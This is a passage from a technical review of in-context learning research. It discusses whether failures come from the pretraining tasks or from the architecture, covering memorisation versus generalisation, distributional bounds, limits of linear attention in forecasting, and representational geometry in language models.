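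Hill and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to find the signature in a language model. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, words to decode from a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. They compared a shift of 13, which is common in online text, with the rarer shift of 4, using 150 prompts for each. The model got 43% right with a shift of 13 and 10% with a shift of 4. As in the regression experiments, the unfamiliar prompts had larger leading singular values and less consistent directions. But the two shifts differ in more than familiarity, because encoding and decoding are the same operation with a shift of 13. A model that encodes by mistake therefore still gets the right answer with 13 but not with 4. The prompts also stated the shift, so the low score may reflect difficulty applying the rule more than difficulty learning it from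 the examples.

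## Do the pretraining tasks or the architecture limit what can be learned in context?

When a regression transformer fails only on directions that were missing from its training inputs, the limit comes from the training data. In other cases the limit may come from the architecture, because no choice of weights would let the network compute the right answer from a prompt of finite length. More varied pretraining should fix the first kind of failure but cannot fix the second.

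### The best predictor for the pretraining tasks

Training rewards a model for low average error over its training prompts. If the error is squared, no predictor can do better on those prompts than the posterior mean, which averages the answers of all the training tasks and weights each task by its probability given the demonstrations. For tasks $w_1, \dots, w_K$ and demonstrations $S$, it is

$$\hat{y}(x_q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(w_k \mid S)\, f_{w_k}(x_q), \qquad p(w_k \mid S) \propto p(w_k)\, p(S \mid w_k)$$

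where $f_{w_k}(x_q)$ is the answer task $k$ gives to the query and $p(w_k)$ is its share of the training prompts. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a trained transformer approximates this predictor. A task that never occurred in training has $p(w) = 0$, and no demonstrations can raise it.

In an invented example, each task is a slope $w$, with $y = wx$ plus noise of variance 1. Pretraining used only slopes 1 and 3, equally often. The test prompt has slope 2.5, and for simplicity every demonstration is $x = 1$, $y = 2.5$. Slope 1 misses each output by 1.5 and slope 3 misses it by 0.5, so each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of slope 3 by $\exp((1.5^2 - 0.5^2)/2) = e \approx 2.7$. The last column of the table gives the estimate of a different predictor, which allows any slope and has a normal prior with mean 2 and variance 1.

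| Demonstrations | Probability of slope 3 | Estimated slope, only 1 and 3 allowed | Estimated slope, every slope allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.48 |

After one demonstration, the predictor with two memorised slopes is nearly right by accident. Further demonstrations make it less accurate by pushing it towards the nearer of those slopes, while the other predictor keeps improving.

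On a familiar task, the memorising predictor is instead the more accurate one. If the true slope is 3 and both demonstrations are $x = 1$, $y = 3$, it estimates 2.96 and the other predictor estimates 2.67. A model that only has to do well on its training tasks should therefore memorise them if it can, so we need to explain why transformers ever do anything else.

### From memorising to generalising

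Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three synthetic problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. For each problem, they sampled a fixed number of training tasks, $D$, from a wider distribution. They compared the models' outputs with those of a memorising predictor, which allows only the $D$ training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which allows every task in the distribution.

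The models behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised first and memorised later, so longer training made them worse on new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns as a trade-off between fit and complexity. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

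$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term is the penalty for its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A longer list of tasks compresses to a larger file, so the penalty grows with $D$. More training gives more weight to the difference in loss, which eventually outweighs the penalty. The model's prediction is a blend of the two predictors, with weights that depend on $\eta$.

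With three fitted parameters ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$), the formula closely matched the transformers' outputs, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression. It was also consistent with the finding that networks with wider MLPs memorised more. But Wurgaft and colleagues modelled only the outputs on sequences from the training tasks, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the mechanisms by training a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states. A model can generalise by counting which states followed the current state earlier in the prompt, or memorise by identifying which of the $K$ chains produced the prompt and using that chain's stored probabilities.

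The researchers traced the circuits by replacing the signal between two components with its average and measuring how much the output changed. The generalising model used an induction circuit, whose second layer averaged what had followed every earlier occurrence of the current state.

The memorising model did no such matching. Its first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states, its second attention layer averaged these encodings over the whole prompt, and its last MLP combined the average with the current state:

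$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head and $\varphi_n$ a task vector. When they patched the vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model predicted with B's probabilities. The vector therefore identifies the task, and the last MLP acts on that information. Linear decoders suggested that the vector encodes how probable each stored chain is, rather than the frequencies in the prompt. If so, the circuit, like the two-slope predictor, fails on a new chain because it can express the chain only as a mixture of stored ones.

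The number of chains determined which circuit formed. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised. With more, it formed the induction circuit first, but would still eventually memorise if there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the network learns each circuit. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit's previous-token head, without changing what the network computes, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain, it rose tenfold. The effect of slowing the head is hard to explain purely by loss and complexity, because slowing it changes neither the loss nor the complexity of either predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues could refit their parameters to match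 the shift, but that wouldn't explain why it happens.

The upper threshold appears to be a limit on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP meant that memorising stopped helping at a tenth as many chains. A smaller network can therefore generalise because it lacks the capacity to memorise.

### How far the generalising predictor reaches

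A generalising predictor also depends on its pretraining distribution. It learns rare tasks more slowly than common ones, and Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound on how slowly. Let $\pi$ be the density of the pretraining tasks, $\theta^*$ the true task and $T$ the number of examples in the prompt. If the model is exactly the Bayesian predictor, the expected divergence between the tasks it infers and the true one is at most

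$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets which divergence is meant. The theorem also assumes that $\pi$ is continuous with a finite variance, that the likelihood of the data changes smoothly with the task, and that extreme likelihood ratios are under control.

The important quantity is $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$. For one-dimensional tasks with variance 1 and a true task at $\theta^* = 10$, it is about 51 under a normal distribution and about 9.7 under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls off much more slowly. This part of the bound therefore requires only about a fifth as many examples under the Student-t distribution. If the density at $\theta^*$ is zero, the error does not vanish however long the prompt is.

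In experiments on linear regression, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on task distributions with equal variance but different tails, then moved the test tasks away from the centre. Training on light-tailed distributions gave the lowest error when the shift was small, and training on heavy-tailed ones gave the lowest error when it was large.

However, a second theorem, which assumes bounded and suitably smooth models, gives weaker guarantees for heavy-tailed distributions when the number of training tasks is limited. In the experiments, heavy tails lost their advantage when training tasks were few. A shortage of training tasks did more harm when sequences had long memory. Cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on the sequences with the longest memory but barely changed it on those with the shortest.

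Training tasks are often more structured than samples from a smooth density. For example, they may lie in only a few subspaces. Azizian and Hasan list Soo Min Kwon and colleagues' analysis of low-dimensional subspaces among the studies that found only limited extrapolation to new tasks. A short calculation, not taken from either paper, shows where that limit can lie for one layer of linear attention.

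Assume noiseless regression on Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction. The layer's expected squared error is quadratic in the weight vector $w$, so it depends on the training tasks only through the average of $ww^\top$. Suppose half of the tasks lie along the horizontal axis and half along the vertical. That average is the same as for tasks spread evenly over the plane, so training leads to the same weights in both cases, and the layer does as well on the task $(1, 1)$ as on the tasks it trained on. In general, with $n$ demonstrations and training tasks spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, the best preconditioner is

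$$A = \frac{n}{n + r + 1} P$$

where $P$ projects onto the span of the training tasks. For a task at right angles to that span, the layer's predictions average to zero. Inside the span, this simple learner generalises further than an ideal Bayesian one would. A Bayesian learner that has met only tasks on the two axes gives $(1, 1)$ no probability, and it would force the demonstrations onto whichever axis fits them better.

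Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee for a different kind of shift, in which familiar tasks occur with new frequencies. They measure the shift from the pretraining distribution $\pi$ to the test distribution $\mu$ by the chi-squared divergence. For a countable set of tasks,

$$\chi^2(\mu, \pi) + 1 = \sum_w \frac{\mu(w)^2}{\pi(w)}$$

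If the test contains only tasks that together made up 1% of pretraining, and keeps their relative frequencies, the sum is 100. It becomes infinite if the test includes any task that never occurred in pretraining.

Their bound on the transformer's excess error has two parts. One is the error of the posterior mean itself. The other is proportional to

$$\sqrt{(\chi^2(\mu, \pi) + 1)\, \mathcal{E}}$$

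where $\mathcal{E}$ is how far the trained network falls short of the posterior mean on the pretraining distribution. A large enough network with enough pretraining data can make $\mathcal{E}$ as small as necessary, so for any finite shift the error of the posterior mean eventually dominates. For $n$ demonstrations with $d$ input dimensions, that error shrinks at the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the function. No estimator can improve on this rate, even if it has the test distribution in advance.

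The result covers regression on bounded functions with Gaussian noise. It assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest pretraining loss, and a larger shift may require a larger network and more data. Ma and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still help when the test includes tasks outside the support of the pretraining distribution.

### Failures the ideal predictor would avoid

The limit discussed so far applies even to the ideal predictor, which can be wrong on a task outside its training distribution. A network can also fail where the ideal predictor would succeed. A likelihood-ratio study by Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, seems to report such a failure, although they do not describe it that way.

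A two-layer transformer was trained to tell which of two Gaussian clouds a query point came from. Each prompt has 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions. The clouds are centred at $k - \mu$ and $k + \mu$, where $\mu$ is a random unit vector and $k$ is a random shift, both new in every prompt. The optimal statistic is the log-likelihood ratio, which here equals $2\mu \cdot (x - k)$ and is positive when the second cloud is the more likely source.

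| | Accuracy | Correlation with the true log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, shifts as in training (standard deviation 3 per coordinate) | 78.3% | 0.86 |
| Transformer, larger shifts (standard deviation 9) | 64.7% ± 4.8 | 0.57 |
| Oracle given the true $\mu$ and $k$ | 84.6% | 1 |

On familiar shifts, the transformer scores 78.3%, close to the best score possible from the demonstrations. The oracle scores 84.6%, but it has the true $\mu$ and $k$, which the transformer has to estimate from 32 noisy points. A rough calculation of how much this estimation lowers the score puts the best possible learner at about 79%. Chaudhry and Gadkari treat the full difference between the transformer and the oracle as an optimality gap, which overstates the model's failure.

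The network does fail on larger shifts, where it drops to 64.7%. The typical length of $k$ was about 12 in training and 36 in the test, so the two ranges barely overlap. The best rule estimates the midpoint between the two clouds and subtracts it, which works equally well wherever the clouds are. Even a Bayesian predictor with a prior for the smaller shifts would lose almost nothing, because 32 points locate the midpoint so precisely that the prior hardly matters. The drop therefore comes from the network's approximation of the ideal predictor, which did not extend beyond the range of its training data.

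The guarantee from Ma and colleagues doesn't cover classification, and it wouldn't help here even if it did, because the chi-squared divergence between the test and training distributions is infinite. Every shift has nonzero density under the training distribution, but the divergence between two normal distributions with the same mean is finite only if the test variance is less than twice the training variance. Here the test variance is nine times the training variance.

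Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, prove that training can leave such a hole in a one-layer softmax transformer. Their assumptions are restrictive. Every input is one of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, each appears equally often in the prompt, and the label is a linear function of the input (noiseless in the main result). The model predicts by comparing the query with the inputs and averaging their labels. After training, it attends almost entirely to demonstrations whose input is identical to the query, which gives the right answer.

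Deng and colleagues then test the model on a new set of $K$ perpendicular vectors. For a query $u$, the attention score of a demonstration with input $u'$ is proportional to

$$u' \cdot P u - (u' \cdot \bar{v})(u \cdot \bar{v})$$

where $P$ now projects onto the span of the training vectors and $\bar{v}$ is their average, scaled to length 1. If the new vectors are all at right angles to the old ones, every score is zero. The model then attends equally to all $K$ inputs and outputs their average label, whatever the query.

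The model can also fail within the familiar space. Suppose the training vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the test vectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. When the query is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the matching input gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0, so the model picks the matching input. When the query is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which equals $\bar{v}$, both inputs get a score of 0 and the model splits its attention evenly between them.

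This happens because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores. The training vectors all have the same component along $\bar{v}$, so that component never helped the model distinguish them, and training did not push the model to use it. The model could have answered all of these queries by copying the label of an identical input.

### Linear attention and time series

The clearest theoretical case for an architectural limit comes from forecasting, where large transformers often do no better than simple linear models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, study stable autoregressive processes, in which each value is a fixed combination of the previous $p$ values plus noise:

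$$x_t = \rho_1 x_{t-1} + \rho_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \rho_p x_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

The transformer receives the series as overlapping windows. Each window except the last is a demonstration containing $p$ consecutive values and the value that came next. The last window has the latest $p$ values and a blank, which one layer of linear attention (without softmax or an MLP) has to fill in.

For $p = 1$, the layer's forecast has the form

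$$\hat{x}_{n+1} = (a\, G_1 + b\, G_2 + c\, G_3)\, x_n$$

where $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are the averages of $x_i^2$, $x_i x_{i+1}$ and $x_{i+1}^2$ over the context, and training sets $a$, $b$ and $c$. The ideal forecast is $\rho x_n$, with a constant coefficient. The three averages vary by chance from one context to the next, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ makes the bracket equal $\rho$ every time. As the context grows, the averages settle down and the forecast approaches the ideal one.

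Zhou and colleagues prove this for every $p$. Even with the best weights, the layer's error at any finite context length $n$ exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at least $\rho^\top \Delta_n \rho$, where $\Delta_n$ is a positive definite matrix. If the process is Gaussian, this gap shrinks no faster than $1/n$.

The theorem compares linear attention with the best linear predictor, which has the true coefficients built in, so its only error is the noise and no forecaster could beat it. The $1/n$ gap establishes an architectural limit, because the layer does worse than this benchmark even when its weights are the best possible for one particular process. It doesn't establish that linear attention is worse than ordinary regression on the same context, because a regression has to estimate the coefficients and would also do worse than the benchmark, by roughly $p/n$ times the noise variance.

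To forecast several steps ahead, the model feeds each forecast back in as if it were data. Zhou and colleagues report that the forecasts then collapse exponentially towards the mean, that errors compound, and that linear regression does better at every horizon. The best possible forecast can also collapse towards the mean. If $p = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the best forecast ten steps ahead is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, times the current value. So only the model's error beyond that of the best possible forecast is evidence of failure.

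The lower bound does not automatically carry over to a full transformer. The proof relies on the layer's output being a product of context averages and recent values, and softmax attention and MLPs both change that form. For a single known process, an MLP would eliminate the gap, because the final window contains the latest $p$ values and a standard MLP can compute a fixed linear combination of them without attention.

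When the process is unknown, the closest result is a theorem by Ma and colleagues that three layers with softmax attention and wide enough MLPs can approximate the posterior mean as closely as desired at any fixed context length. The theorem covers independent demonstrations rather than time series, so the question remains open, but there is no sign of the same obstacle. Practical forecasting transformers have softmax and MLPs, so their failures probably have another explanation.

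### Separating the two accounts

The accounts predict different results when researchers vary the data and the network separately.

| Change | If the pretraining tasks set the limit | If the architecture sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More varied tasks, same network | The failure shrinks | The failure remains |
| More expressive network, same tasks | The failure remains, or grows as memorising gets easier | The failure shrinks |

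Several results fit the middle column. Gibson and colleagues got the same network to generalise by training it on more chains, and Azizian and Hasan made theirs more robust by changing only the shape of the task distribution. In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, wider MLPs made memorising more likely on the same data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the networks lacked expressive power. The bound for linear attention belongs in the last column because it holds even with the best possible weights, which no pretraining data could improve.

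Gibson and colleagues also varied both factors together. Their stripped-down circuit has no matching step and has to pass everything about the prompt through a task vector of fixed size. It came close to the best generalising predictor only when it had many training chains and a task vector with about 100 dimensions, the number of transition probabilities in a chain. It still memorised when the vector was that large but there were few chains, and it could not represent what it needed when there were many chains but the vector was much smaller. Researchers who vary only one factor could therefore blame the wrong one.

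Even the full grid doesn't account for how training unfolds. At 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues trained the same network 64 times on the same task distribution, changing only the random seed. Some runs developed the induction circuit early, while others had not developed it after 50,000 steps. With only one run per condition, researchers could easily mistake this variation between seeds for a limit in the data or the architecture.

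## Why are some labelling rules harder to learn in context than others?

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether a rule the model fails to learn was too far from those tasks. Researchers can instead give the model many rules of the same form and vary one property. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, varied the direction in the model's hidden states that determines the labels. They argue that a model learns a rule more easily the more its hidden states already vary along that direction.

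### Labels from the model's own hidden states

The method comes from Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. Run the model on a sentence, average the hidden states of its tokens at some layer, and call the result $h_i$. Then choose a direction $w$ and label the sentence by the side it falls on:

$$y_i = 1 \text{ if } w \cdot h_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

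The prompt lists sentences with their labels, and the model has to label a new one.

Most of the directions are principal components of the sentences' hidden states, numbered in order of decreasing variance. Xiong and colleagues used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. They also used a logistic-regression axis, the direction that a linear classifier finds when trained on the dataset's own labels, such as whether a sentence describes something immoral. A rule along that axis nearly matches a familiar category, while one along component 512 splits the sentences in a way that probably no reader could name.

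They took each of these eight axes at five layers, which gives 40 rules per model. For each rule, they sampled 100 sequences of 500 labelled sentences and ran each sequence again with the 0s and 1s swapped, making 200 trials per rule. The swap cancels any preference the model has for one digit. They recorded the model's predictions at successive sentences, so each sequence can be used to measure accuracy after a few demonstrations and after hundreds.

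Eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, did this task on sentences about everyday morality. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and it rose faster and further on the logistic-regression axis and components 1 to 8 than on components 32, 128 and 512. Xiong and colleagues found the same split when they tested Qwen3 4B on five datasets, including film reviews and sentences to judge for grammaticality.

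Variance cannot be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ji-An and colleagues found the same ordering among the components, but accuracy was higher on the logistic-regression axis than on the components, even though no direction has more variance than component 1. They suggest that the axis's clear meaning helps. Accuracy on a given component also differed between layers in ways that neither variance nor meaning seemed to explain.

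Some of the difficulty may also arise because each sentence gets its label before it enters the prompt. There it follows up to 499 other sentences, and its hidden states change. A change that is negligible compared with the spread along component 1 could easily push a sentence across the boundary on component 512, and its label would then no longer match the model's current state. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so it is unclear how accurately even a perfect reader of the in-context states could predict labels on the weak components.

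### Capacity, radius, dimension and signal-to-noise ratio

Xiong and colleagues then measured how well the two classes separate in the final layer as demonstrations accumulate. At each point in the prompt, the final-layer vectors of sentences labelled 0 form one cloud, and the vectors of sentences labelled 1 form another.

Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can keep a whole cloud on one side. First subtract the overall mean, then scale each cloud so that its centre is at distance 1 from the origin. Draw a random direction $g$ and find the closest vector $v^*(g)$ for which every point $s$ in the cloud satisfies $s \cdot v^* \le 0$. The capacity $\alpha$ of the cloud is the inverse of the average squared correction:

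$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_g \, \lVert v^*(g) - g \rVert^2$$

The capacity of the pair is the harmonic mean of the two values.

Radius and dimension come from the same calculation. For each $g$, one point in or between the members of the cloud, the anchor point, determines the correction. If $\delta(g)$ is the anchor point's displacement from the centre, the standard definitions are

$$R^2 = \mathbb{E}_g \, \lVert \delta(g) \rVert^2, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_g \left( g \cdot \frac{\delta(g)}{\lVert \delta(g) \rVert} \right)^2$$

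$R$ measures how widely the cloud spreads relative to its distance from the origin, and $D$ is roughly the number of directions it spreads in. For a ball-shaped cloud with many dimensions, capacity is approximately $(1 + 1/R^2)/D$.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between the two centres with the spread around them. Let $\Delta^2$ be the squared distance between the centres divided by the total variance within a class. For equally spread clouds and one labelled example per class, the ratio is

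$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2}{\sqrt{1/D_{PR} + \Delta^2 (C_0 + C_1) + S}}$$

$D_{PR}$ is another count of the directions of spread, $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the shares of each class's variance along the line between the centres, and $S$ is the overlap between the directions in which the two classes vary.

For a small example, put one class at $(1, s)$ and $(1, -s)$ and the other at $(-1, s)$ and $(-1, -s)$. Each cloud has dimension 1 and a radius of at most $s$. (The capacities below leave out an extra coordinate that Xiong and colleagues add so that the boundary need not pass through the origin.)

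| Spread $s$ | Capacity | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 5.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The vertical line through the origin separates the classes perfectly in every row, but both measures fall because the spread in the irrelevant direction grows. A rule along a weak principal component resembles the last row, with a small difference in the relevant direction and large differences in many others. Low capacity therefore does not show that the hidden states lack the class information.

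### The correlations with accuracy

With more demonstrations, the clouds became easier to separate on the axes that the models learned well, but barely changed on components 32, 128 and 512. The last two columns give each measure's correlation with accuracy, first for the eight models on the morality sentences and then for Qwen3 4B on the five datasets.

| Measure | Easy axes | Hard axes | Eight models | Five datasets |
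|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rises | Stays low | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Radius | Falls | Little change or a slight rise | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension | Falls | Little change or a slight rise | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Rises sharply | Stays near zero | 0.71 | 0.34 |

In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues report much weaker figures for the five datasets. Dimension accounts for about 76% of the variance in accuracy in the first setting and 34% in the second, while the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for 50% and 12%. The four measures are also not independent pieces of evidence, since capacity, radius and dimension come from one calculation.

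Part of the correlation between accuracy and separation is there by construction. Suppose the hidden states at a layer are roughly Gaussian and the sentences are split at zero along one component. If that component has 10% of the total variance, $\Delta^2 \approx 0.27$ at that layer. If it has 0.01%, $\Delta^2 \approx 0.00025$. The classes are therefore far better separated on the leading components before the model sees any demonstrations. If the leading components are easier to learn for any reason, even one unrelated to separation, accuracy and separation will correlate across axes.

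Pooling the data adds to the problem, as it did with Hill and colleagues' spectral signature. Each data point is one combination of model, axis, layer and number of demonstrations. Accuracy and separation both differ between easy and hard axes, and both rise with more demonstrations on the easy axes. A more demanding test would fix the axis and the number of demonstrations, then check whether models with better-separated states are also more accurate. Xiong and colleagues do not report correlations within conditions in the main text or the appendix.

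The increase in separation as demonstrations accumulate is better evidence, because the construction of the labels does not guarantee it. But the final layer is too late to look for a cause, as it was for the spectral signature. Xiong and colleagues describe the measured vectors as sentence representations, formed by averaging over tokens. No attention head comes after the final layer to move information between tokens, so a word's final-layer state can affect only the prediction of the next token. The model predicts the label later, after the marker "Score:", so separation among the words' states cannot produce a correct label. If the average also included the position where the model predicts the label, the state there would be one matrix multiplication away from the answer, and would tend to separate simply because the answers were right.

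Separation and accuracy could still share a cause in earlier layers. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) measured manifold capacity layer by layer, for both whole sentences and the last token, which is a better way to look for such a cause. *From Compression to Expression* reports that early layers form compact representations that distinguish tasks, and that later layers turn them into output. If so, the final layer mostly shows how the model used its task representation.

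Xiong and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states. A direct test of their account could amplify each sentence's hidden states along component 512 while the model runs, without changing the labels. If low variance makes the rule hard to learn, accuracy should rise.

### A learner that compares class averages

Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learners. Each learner received the same final-layer vectors and labels, one at a time, and predicted the next label.

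| Learner | What it stores | How it chooses a label |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The average of each class | The class with the nearer average |
| Exemplar | Every demonstration | The class with more total similarity to the query |
| Nearest neighbour | Every demonstration | The label of the closest one |
| Online gradient descent | A linear rule | The rule's output; each error then adjusts the rule |
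| Bayesian class means | Each class's average and its uncertainty | The more probable class |
| Kalman filter | A linear rule and the uncertainty of its weights | The rule's output; uncertain weights change more |

For each learner and rule, they fitted one scale factor to the language model's log-odds of answering 1, then counted how often the learner and the language model gave the same answer. Of the six learners, the prototype learner matched the language models best, both across the eight models and across the five datasets. It agreed with them only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even this learner describes them only roughly.

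The more flexible linear learners labelled more sentences correctly than a prototype-like learner would from the same vectors. The hidden states therefore contain class information that a simple rule can learn from the demonstrations but the models don't use. Ji-An and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 8B performed well below an ideal observer of its own activations. Neither result shows that the information reaches the position where the model predicts the label.

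The prototype result suggests another explanation for why weak directions are hard, which I illustrate with a calculation that is not in the paper. A prototype learner classifies along the difference between the two class averages. Suppose that the states vary with standard deviation 1 horizontally and 10 vertically, and that the label is the sign of the horizontal coordinate. The class averages then differ by about 1.6 horizontally. After 250 demonstrations of each class, they also typically differ by about 0.9 vertically, by chance. The chance difference is smaller, but the learner multiplies it by the query's vertical coordinate, which is typically around 10, and multiplies the real difference by the horizontal coordinate, which is typically around 1. The chance difference therefore usually outweighs the real one, and the learner gets only about 63% right. Least squares gets over 98% from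 the same data because it corrects for the unequal variances. If the label is the sign of the vertical coordinate instead, the prototype learner reaches about 94% with only five demonstrations per class.

On this view, the learning rule causes the failure by giving every direction its raw weight, so the pattern Xiong and colleagues found would appear even if every class were perfectly decodable and the model never reorganised its states. One plain gradient step from zero also produces the prototype direction when the labels are −1 and 1 and equally common. Ahn and colleagues' preconditioner would correct for the unequal variances, but the pretrained models here behave more as if they lacked one.

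### Concept subspaces

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, do intervene on hidden states. Their starting point is a regression problem in which the tasks vary in only a few directions. The weight vector is $w = U\beta$, where $U$ has $r$ perpendicular columns of length 1 and $r$ is much smaller than the number of input dimensions. They prove that a ridge-regression prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

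$$f(x) = (U^\top x) \cdot \hat{\beta} + \text{leakage}$$

The estimate $\hat{\beta}$ uses only the $r$ relevant coordinates, so its error depends on $r$. The leakage comes from chance correlations between relevant and irrelevant coordinates in the demonstrations. It shrinks with more demonstrations but grows with the total variance of the irrelevant coordinates, the same kind of noise that makes the prototype learner fail.

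A model that already knew the subspace could discard any component outside it. In the theoretical model of *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), as in the earlier calculation for one layer of linear attention, the learner acquires this knowledge during pretraining and projects its estimate onto the span of the pretraining tasks. High variance along a direction outside that span would then not help.

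Tang and colleagues looked for such a subspace in the language model Llama 3 8B. They gave it prompts with 12 demonstrations of a factual relation, such as country to capital, and used 34 relations in all. They collected the hidden states of the last token at layer 30 of 32 and found the directions that covaried most with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. About 70 of the 4,096 dimensions captured 98% of this covariation. They then ran the model on prompts without a consistent relation and replaced parts of its layer-30 state with the corresponding parts from a clean run on the same query.

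| State copied from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |

In Qwen2.5 7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7% of the gap. In a second test on Llama, replacing the subspace component with one from a prompt for a different relation made the model give the other relation's answer 58.8% of the time. The rate was 2.3% for random subspaces of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace from unrelated tasks.

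These interventions show that the subspace affects the output, which the correlations from Xiong and colleagues cannot show. They show less clearly that the subspace represents the task. Tang and colleagues built it from the output vectors of the correct answers, measured it two layers before the end, and copied in a state from a run on the same query. The model may already have computed "Paris" by then, and the patch may only carry "Paris" across. The swap between relations doesn't rule this out, because it uses the same entity in both runs. The control subspaces don't rule it out either, since there is no particular reason for them to contain the right answers. Copying the component from a run with the same relation but a different country would distinguish the two explanations. If the patch carries the relation, the model should still name the capital of the country in the query.

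The dimensions outside the subspace also matter more than the table suggests. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the changes produced by demonstrations and added them to a run without demonstrations. When they added only the changes outside the subspace, accuracy rose from 39% with one demonstration to 58% with twelve, compared with about 66% for changes inside the subspace and 75% for the full model. On a task where the model had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish, the subspace recovered 40.5% of the gap and the whole state recovered 72%. The theory doesn't apply directly to these prompts, because its main error bound requires at least on the order of $r$ demonstrations, and Tang and colleagues used 12 with a subspace of about 70 dimensions.

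Their subspace also differs from Xiong and colleagues' leading components. Tang and colleagues chose directions by their relation to the answers, regardless of how much variance they had, and did not test whether rules outside the subspace are harder to learn. The two results are compatible, but Tang and colleagues' interventions do not support Xiong and colleagues' claim about variance.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines more directly the step where a weak direction might fail. It studies sentence classification with arbitrary labels in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The circuit it describes resembles the one that Cho and colleagues traced, in which later heads match the query against information stored at the labels. Gao and Gao add that about twenty middle-layer heads write the class of each demonstration's sentence at its label, along a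 single direction per task. In one experiment, replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class lowered the correct label's log-probability, relative to the other label's, by 2.87. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class changed this difference by only 0.08.

Their classes were all based on familiar distinctions, such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish. Repeating the swap with classes defined by component 512 would show whether the middle-layer heads fail to write a weak distinction into the label's hidden state or the later heads fail to match it once it is written.

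## Can a model separate the classes and still give the wrong label?

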